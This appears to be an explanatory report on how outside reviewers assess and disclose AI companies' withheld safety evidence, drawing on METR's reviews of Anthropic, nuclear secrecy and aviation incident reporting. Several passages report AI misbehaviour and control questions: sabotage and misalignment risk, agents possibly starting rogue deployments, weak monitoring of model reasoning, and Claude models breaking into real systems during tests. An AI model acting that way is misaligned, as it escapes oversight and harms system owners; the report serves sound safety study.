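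The study still suggests that classified information gave the cleared staff no large advantage on those questions. Most of the questions were about events such as elections and conflicts, which get plenty of public reporting. Outsiders would be at a much greater disadvantage in forecasting the result of a secret hacking test if they didn't know the tasks.

AI evaluators are well placed to use scored forecasts because many of their questions can be answered within weeks. They can predict how much a score will rise with a larger budget, or whether a second team will find a fault in the test. They cannot do the same with forecasts that a model will help cause a disaster, because such disasters are rare and a successful safeguard would prevent them.

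### What one small team can do

A cleared evaluation team could adopt several of these remedies without more staff. Before a meeting, each member could write down the probability they give to the model being dangerous and the facts behind that estimate, marking any facts that others may not know. The chair would read these out before giving an opinion. This addresses the hidden profile directly and takes perhaps an hour. The team would need permission from whoever controls the compartments to share the facts among its members. If that person refuses, the team's report could at least state that some members had relevant information they could not discuss.

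The team could also record which conclusions depend on earlier ones and set a date for scoring its forecasts. In 2002 the managers saw no need for a devil's advocate, so the team could have someone play that role on every major assessment instead of leaving the decision to the manager.

None of this would reveal a mistake that every member shares. In the invented case, all four evaluators used weak elicitation, and none had a missing fact to contribute. Finding such a mistake takes a second team that can run the model and choose its own methods. The CIA's contractors had neither the time nor the independent information to do this, and the weapons laboratories' formal red teams would be of little use without access to the data. The second team could be small and would not need to repeat the whole evaluation. In the invented case, a few weeks spent trying to raise the 12% score would have been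 enough.

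## How do outsiders review withheld AI evidence?

Some AI companies show an outside team part of their unpublished evidence under a nondisclosure agreement and let the team publish a verdict. The public gets the verdict and some of the reasoning, but often not the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that reviews companies' risk reports, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence this way several times since 2025. Its reviews have found mistakes, but the public still has to trust a good deal that it can't check.

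### Four reviews of one company

Anthropic's first report of this kind covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low. Anthropic published it in October 2025 as practice for possible future obligations, along with an internal review by two named colleagues and an independent review by METR.

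METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nonpublic material Anthropic gave a small METR team: the full report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and its evidence that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic chose what to redact and asked METR to comment publicly on those choices. METR found the redactions small and justified on balance, though some redacted material mattered to its conclusions, including an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told the public that it had shared this estimate with METR.

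METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. METR could not publish the answers, but it got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this is weak evidence because it managed only one interview before publication.

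The checklist led to a correction. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Evaluators read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and training pressure can make it less trustworthy. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR agreed that the risk was low. As Anthropic made changes, METR's list of objections shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor ones to 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had the right to check the review before publication but made no changes to it.

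The next review, in March 2026, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared five passages that it had removed from the public version and a draft review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review. In the end, METR reworded one minor point that would have revealed too much about the model's training. METR thought that the five passages would have told the public little about the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

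Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. METR downgraded one objection after Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan had failed on 4% of its training environments, and that people had then checked those environments and found they looked no worse than the rest. Anthropic also admitted that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model would probably have scored lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about errors in the other experiments. METR dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why the model's behaviour had changed, but the explanation is unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge it.

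METR made one of its best observations without secret access. Anthropic's report said that none of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But the company's published technical report on the model showed that five of them had at first thought this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

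METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended reading the review of the original. Publishing both lets readers see what was wrong with the report before Anthropic revised it, which a single final review would not have shown.

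METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was much more critical. It examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR saw an internal review, monitoring results, and the questions and follow-up from another staff survey. It did not think the section adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

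METR (2026) nevertheless accepted the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests had since indicated that the model could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the section, and again published both an original and an updated review. A news story could have accurately reported that METR agreed with Anthropic while omitting the more useful finding that Anthropic's method did not work. If Anthropic used the same survey on a stronger model, it might reach the same reassuring conclusion when it was no longer true.

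In October 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developers did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and included that review in its *Risk Report* (2026). Claude's review might catch errors in the argument, but it is hardly independent.

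For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could again veto or redact the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

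Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that were missing from the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the two earlier sabotage reviews, METR had found that the redactions did not hide a serious weakness. This time the public report alone gave too favourable a view, which its readers learned because a reviewer had seen both versions.

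### Four companies, one procedure

When outsiders review a company's own report, they start from the questions the company chose to answer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead set the questions and put them to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

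Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report that included only the nonpublic facts the companies had approved for disclosure. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication, but they had no right to approve or block it. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

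The public report opens with a "redaction summary statement," in which METR states that no company withheld anything important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers of an ordinary redacted document cannot tell whether a blacked-out line hides a trade secret or a weakness in the argument. Here, METR has read the withheld text and gives readers its opinion on whether that text matters to the conclusions.

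METR acknowledges the procedure's limits. Any company could withdraw without public notice, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part, disliked the findings and left. METR also used its own judgement about which redactions were important enough to mention. Companies removed some interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR did not flag every removal.

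METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, as most careful writers would. But METR also said that it depends on good relations with the four companies it examined, and that this affected its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This is a loss, because METR had examined all four in the same way at the same time, and hardly anyone else could have compared them.

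### What each level of access reveals

METR's reviewers had different amounts of access in each review, which the word "independent" does not convey. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three standard levels, which combine access to the model with information about it.

| Level | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can detect | When it might be enough |
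|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers ("black-box" access) and basic facts about its training and safeguards | Obvious weaknesses and some dangerous abilities | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Some internal signals and the ability to train the model further ("grey-box"), plus details of the company's test methods | Abilities that ordinary prompting misses, and a better estimate of the model's upper limit | A large jump in ability |
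| AL3 | The model's full internal workings ("white-box") and the company's complete test reports | Dangerous behaviour that questions and answers may never reveal, and mistakes in the company's own tests | A decision about release that depends on the result |

Internal signals help reviewers assess rare answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A reviewer who asks 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. But a reviewer who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

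The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of two Claude models had about a week. In a week a team can run its existing tests, but it usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

In the invented case, a reviewer with a week and AL1 access would probably use the common method and get 12%, like the other four evaluators. Someone with AL3 access to Evaluator A's files would find the 40% result on the first day. There is also an easy check between these two levels of access. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. If a reviewer had asked Evaluator A whether its internal results contradicted the 12% figure, an honest answer would have exposed the false reassurance without revealing the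 better method.

Deeper access makes leaks more damaging. Reviewers could work out details of a model's design or learn how to get around its safeguards. Those who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and secure reading rooms. Attackers have also targeted METR. They stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data (METR, 2026). METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

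### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

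Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted independent evaluators to see that evidence and share their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they could publish without a company veto, though Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

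Some evidence already suggested that closer access helps. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's own search for security incidents is a better example. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

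Anthropic's staff found the gap before METR had reviewed anything, because they had to gather the evidence for someone else. The National Academies committee suspected that nuclear weapons reviews help in the same way. This case supports the idea, though an especially careful company might have noticed the missing transcripts without METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. METR also says companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for its own research as well as its evaluations.

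Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their report, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably stop inviting it. METR's reviews from May and October plainly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which weakens the charge that METR is too friendly. METR may still have been gentler than a reviewer with no relationship to Anthropic would have been, but outsiders cannot measure that.

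On 5 November METR published two documents based on much deeper access to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It opens with an unusual redaction statement. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

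*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much wording can matter. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it implied more certainty than the private version supported.

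So METR had more access than before but could publish less of what mattered most. This is probably partly because information about the speed of a company's research is more valuable to competitors than most safety test results. But better access doesn't necessarily leave the public better informed, because a reviewer who sees more confidential information also has more to leave out of the published review.

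### A second opinion on the NSA's tests

The government has not publicly named a reviewer for its classified tests. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both help set the standard and make the final decision on whether a model meets it. If the threshold is badly chosen or a test is faulty, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice.

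Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations work mainly for the government under long-term contracts, and include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's centre for national security engineering. They have secure buildings, staff who know cybersecurity, and experience working with the agencies involved. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the AI companies they would assess. Federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to a model.

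A second assessment would take time and money, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, though existing contracts and facilities would keep the cost down. Time may be the harder problem. The EU's code suggests 20 business days for an outside evaluation, which is about 28 calendar days. Developers give the government at most 30 days with a covered model before they release it to partners, so a second assessment would have to run alongside the NSA's or be much shorter.

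The centres would also be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would appoint the centres and already pays for much of their work. Reviewers from rival weapons laboratories have a similar weakness, since they all work for the same department, but they have their own codes and methods. The centres would be much more useful if they could write their own test tasks and choose their own elicitation methods. If they only checked that the NSA had followed its procedure, they would probably miss a flaw in the procedure.

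### What a reader can infer

A reviewer's agreement is informative only if the reviewer would have disagreed with a bad report. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's risk report is sound. If the reviewer endorses 95% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones, an endorsement raises that chance to about 93%. If the reviewer instead endorses 90% of unsound reports, the chance rises only to about 81%.

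Nobody knows these percentages for METR. Its verdict in May shows that it will tell the public when a company's argument fails, so its approval is stronger evidence than approval from a reviewer who has never objected. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk every time, and no catastrophe has tested those conclusions. A reader can reasonably infer that competent people saw more of the evidence and found no reason to think the risk was high, which is weaker than proof that the risk was low.

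The redaction statement helps the reader decide how much to check. If METR reports that nothing important is missing, outside experts can examine and dispute the published argument. They still depend on METR's opinion of what is important, and another expert might have seen a removed detail differently. When METR reports that most of the best evidence is missing, as it did in November, outside experts cannot really check the conclusion. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its conclusion is better read as an informed opinion than as a measurement.

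In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues for a stricter standard. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but was giving a personal view. Cotra argues that outsiders have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. This would also let outsiders evaluate the evaluators, and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

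Readers should also check why the reviewer agreed. METR accepted the low rating in October mainly because the models were not very capable. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

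## How can lessons be shared without revealing capabilities?

An outside reviewer can tell the public that a risk is low, but other evaluators need to know which test was faulty, which safeguard failed or which method raised a score, so that they can check their own work. Some of these lessons would help an attacker as much as a defender, but organisations often keep secret even those that would be nearly useless to an attacker.

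### What each disclosure gives away

Suppose a company tests whether its AI model can get free coffee out of vending machines. The model looks at photographs of a machine and chooses which buttons a tester should press. The test covers 50 kinds of machine, and the company decided in advance that beating 10 would be worrying. With a plain prompt, the model beats 4. Once the evaluators start passing on error codes from the display, it beats 22. The company can choose how much of this to disclose, and each row of the table reveals more than the row above it.

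| What the company discloses | What a machine maker learns | What a coffee thief learns |
|---|---|---|
| It ran a test | Specialists take the risk seriously | The idea may be worth trying |
| The model crossed the threshold | The machines need fixing now | An existing model can do it |
| The score, 22 of 50 | How widespread the problem is | Roughly how many machines to try |
| The elicitation method | Hiding the error codes would help | Give the model the error codes |
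| The test items | Which machines were tested | Which machines to start with |
| The transcripts | How each machine failed | Which buttons to press |

Other evaluators are defenders too, and they mostly need the lower rows. A rival company whose model beat 4 machines would want the elicitation method, because better prompting might raise its score from 4 to 22 too. If it had the list of machines, it might notice that three of the 22 were broken and gave coffee to everyone.

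The news that the model crossed the threshold can help a thief even if it reveals no method. Suppose a thief thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can do this. Trying would take 100 hours, and success would be worth 500 hours of work, so the expected benefit is only 50 hours and the thief doesn't bother. After the announcement, the thief puts the chance at 60%, which raises the expected benefit to 300 hours and makes the search worth starting. The search is also worth continuing after a dozen failures, which would otherwise have suggested that the idea was hopeless.

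Machine makers need this news just as much, since they are unlikely to pay for repairs on a hunch. The decision to announce it therefore depends largely on whether the makers can fix the machines before thieves work out a method.

A company can also reveal a result by not publishing it. If it announced that its last six models were below the capability threshold and publishes nothing about the seventh, readers will guess that the seventh crossed it. The company can avoid this by deciding in advance what it will publish about every model, whatever the result.

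The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, has drawn up a simpler scheme for real tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see and what should stay private. The scheme is deliberately cautious and lets information reach a wider group only when there is high confidence in sharing it. That is sensible for a pathogen protocol, but if the same rule were applied to everything, harmless lessons would also stay private unless somebody argued for their release.

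### How nuclear officials drew the line

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a technical history of the atomic bomb by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Groves, who had compartmentalized the project, supported publication. He expected scientists and journalists to start talking about the bomb, and he thought an official account would show them the limits of what they could say. Alex Wellerstein makes a similar point in *Restricted Data*, a history of nuclear secrecy, where he writes that "disclosure could be a form of control as well" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists).

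Smyth worked under written rules. Information had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to be of little value to a rival, for example because competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it once they knew that the project had succeeded. Another rule allowed facts that a team of about 15 could discover within a year in a good college laboratory. The people who wrote these rules understood that the explosions had already revealed the most useful hint, that the project had succeeded, and they asked what else a rival could work out from it.

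The report therefore explained the physics and the general methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, but left out the bomb's design and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. Other countries could still learn from it which production methods had worked, which could save them years of work on those that had not. The report's effect on the Soviet programme is hard to judge because Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviets much more detail.

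One of the cuts also shows how redaction can backfire. The first version mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from running, and a later edition omitted it. Soviet readers could compare the two editions, and the omission pointed them to the passage.

Hazel O'Leary, Energy Secretary from 1993 to 1997, released much more. According to the Federation of American Scientists, she published a complete list of US nuclear tests with their yields, the amounts of highly enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium, and most of the secret research on laser fusion. The list included 204 tests the government had never announced. Seismologists could use the yields to improve their methods for detecting foreign tests, while a would-be bomb maker learned little, because a yield does not show how to build the device. But the list left out the designers'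 forecasts, so outsiders could not count how often the experts had been surprised.

Laser fusion research was harder to release safely because compressing a fuel pellet with lasers involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. But scientists also wanted to study laser fusion as an energy source, and declassification let university researchers discuss and check work that only people with clearances could read before.

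O'Leary's critics were furious, and a Washington Times columnist compared her first press conference, held on 7 December, to the attack on Pearl Harbor. A reviewer for the Federation of American Scientists, who had been peripherally involved in her initiative, called it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report but agreed with Wellerstein that its lasting effect was limited. Her successors could not take back what she had published, but they were much less inclined to publish more. The reviewer concluded that appointing the right person matters more than writing a good policy. He also noticed that environmentalists, arms controllers and fusion scientists had each wanted different secrets released, and that some of the remaining secrets were of no interest to anyone.

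### Why pilots and reactor operators reported mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that point. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

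In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its analysts may phone the pilot for details. They then return the slip with the pilot's name and remove anything else that identifies the people involved. NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes many of the reports in a public database and a newsletter.

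Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. If they break a rule by accident and tell NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, even if it learns of the mistake in another way. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so the waiver seems to attract people. It is less clear how many crashes the reports have prevented. The reports also can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens, because people choose what to report.

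The nuclear power industry learned a similar lesson. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and nobody was hurt. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that this could happen elsewhere with worse results. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who ran a reactor made by the same company. In March 1979 they made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

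That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO also analyses accidents and near misses and shares the lessons with its members. It keeps its plant reports and grades confidential, but chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers at a private meeting. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that the companies cooperated partly because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

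Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because regulators tightened their rules and operators gained experience over the same period. INPO and federal inspectors also missed damage at Davis-Besse, a plant they had been visiting for years. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

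Because INPO keeps its reports confidential, people living near a plant cannot read the plant's assessment. A campaign group sued for copies that INPO had given to the federal regulator, but in 1992 an appeals court let the regulator withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. The ruling protected companies' willingness to report.

NASA's method would be hard to apply to frontier AI. Removing a pilot's name protects them because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but readers could often guess which of a handful of AI companies had reported an incident. INPO is a closer match, since AI companies are also few and a disaster at one would harm the rest. But most US power companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. AI developers compete for the same customers and have no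 common insurer that rewards good safety work.

### A nuclear filter built from warning signs

Anthropic and NNSA found a partial way around the problem that "born secret" rules cause for companies testing their models. After spending a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, NNSA staff drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company.

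Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations. Testing it was awkward because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and NNSA had to protect classified information. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, ran the classifier on them and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

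In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. For these figures to be consistent, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still flag none of them. Even a rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

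The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it to monitor a share of real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know the company had switched it on.

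NNSA shared the warning signs but not the physics behind them. That protects the secrets, but it leaves Anthropic, like the Oak Ridge staff before Feynman's lecture, with rules it can follow but not extend to new cases. If the list omits a route to a weapon, the test prompts based on NNSA's examples probably omit it too, and the gap would not show up in the 94.8% figure. NNSA's experts would have to keep looking for such gaps as the models change.

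### An agreement among six companies

Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. In March 2025, all the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's executive director listed the members in testimony as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

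Under the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can share vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" that get a model to ignore its safeguards; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break in; and information about dangerous capabilities. The Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had done so, and that the material included collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

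Those things are valuable to share, and some would be reckless to publish. But a faulty test does not clearly fit any of the three categories. In the invented case, Evaluator A could report its 40% score as a dangerous capability, but a colleague who found that everyone's test had a wrong answer key might not think the agreement applied. The agreement also leaves out the many evaluators who work in universities, nonprofits and government institutes. The Forum is reporting on its own scheme, so its account is weak evidence of how much the exchange has improved safety.

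More than a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing, Incident Reporting, Incident Response* (2026) still called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. NASA and the FAA had solved that problem for pilots by promising in advance what would happen to those who reported mistakes.

### Harmless details that companies leave out

A company can share most of what evaluators could learn from its tests without a confidential agreement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three public reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The researchers chose reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. At least two of the three researchers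 independently assessed most of the tests. The group then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what result would prove its conclusion wrong. Security may justify some of these gaps, but it is harmless for a company to state in advance what would change its mind.

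Reed and colleagues also found a case in which a test's format had hidden a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version in which the model chooses one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Both models may already have reached the limit of what the easier version could measure. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice.

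Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is uneven because the humans had taken the harder version of the test. Still, a reader of the original chart would have seen steady progress and missed that the model had reached expert level.

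McCaslin and colleagues also warn that some companies publish results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed those safeguards. An evaluator can check for any of these faults without learning anything about viruses.

### Eleven months without a filter

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a serious mistake. The company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and correct the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without checks that could have stopped even a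 less capable attacker.

The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received a record of the traffic. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model scan everything the contractors had written. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the deliberate tests. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

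Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real risk, but that it made other, undiscovered gaps more likely. It also corrected its February report, which had overlooked these platforms, and raised that report's risk rating from "very low" to "low".

Before April, an attacker who learned of the gap could have looked for a job with one of the vendors. By August the gap was closed, and the information was useful mainly to other developers, who could check whether an internal flag switched off their own filters. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly to prompt these checks. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable.

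The same report contained lessons about training. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), quotes a passage about a bug that had taught a model to misbehave when Anthropic wanted it only to report misbehaviour. The company restarted the training from an earlier point. In another failure, the system that graded models during training could see their private written reasoning, which can make that reasoning less trustworthy. This affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2% to 2.7% for other recent models. Anthropic had repeatedly thought the problem was nearly solved, then found another source of it.

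Anthropic could probably have shared more. According to its own model's review of part of the report, the company had completely removed one of the most informative incidents, and a more abstract version would have been safe. Anthropic called these criticisms fair. An abstract version might have described what kind of safeguard failed and why nobody noticed, without identifying the system.

### Flaws with a patch, and flaws without one

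Dangerous details are easiest to share when the danger is temporary. If a software company is told privately about a security flaw, it can fix the flaw, and others can then study it with less risk. Executive Order 14409 tried to organise this process for flaws found with AI. Section 2(d), as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency and volunteers from industry. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

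Speed matters even after a company has a fix, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. The clearinghouse deals with flaws in software rather than in AI tests, and nobody can remove a dangerous skill from every downloaded copy of a model.

Cryptography is a harder case than ordinary software because replacing a weak method across the internet takes years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail because neither affected a system in use at the time. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and the other worked on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Other experts could check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, since anyone can run the code against a weaker version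 of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys within a few hours. The AES attack is only a speed-up, and verifying it takes more human expertise, even with a computer-checked proof.

In December, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, since the dates might have helped a rival estimate how long the work would take. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

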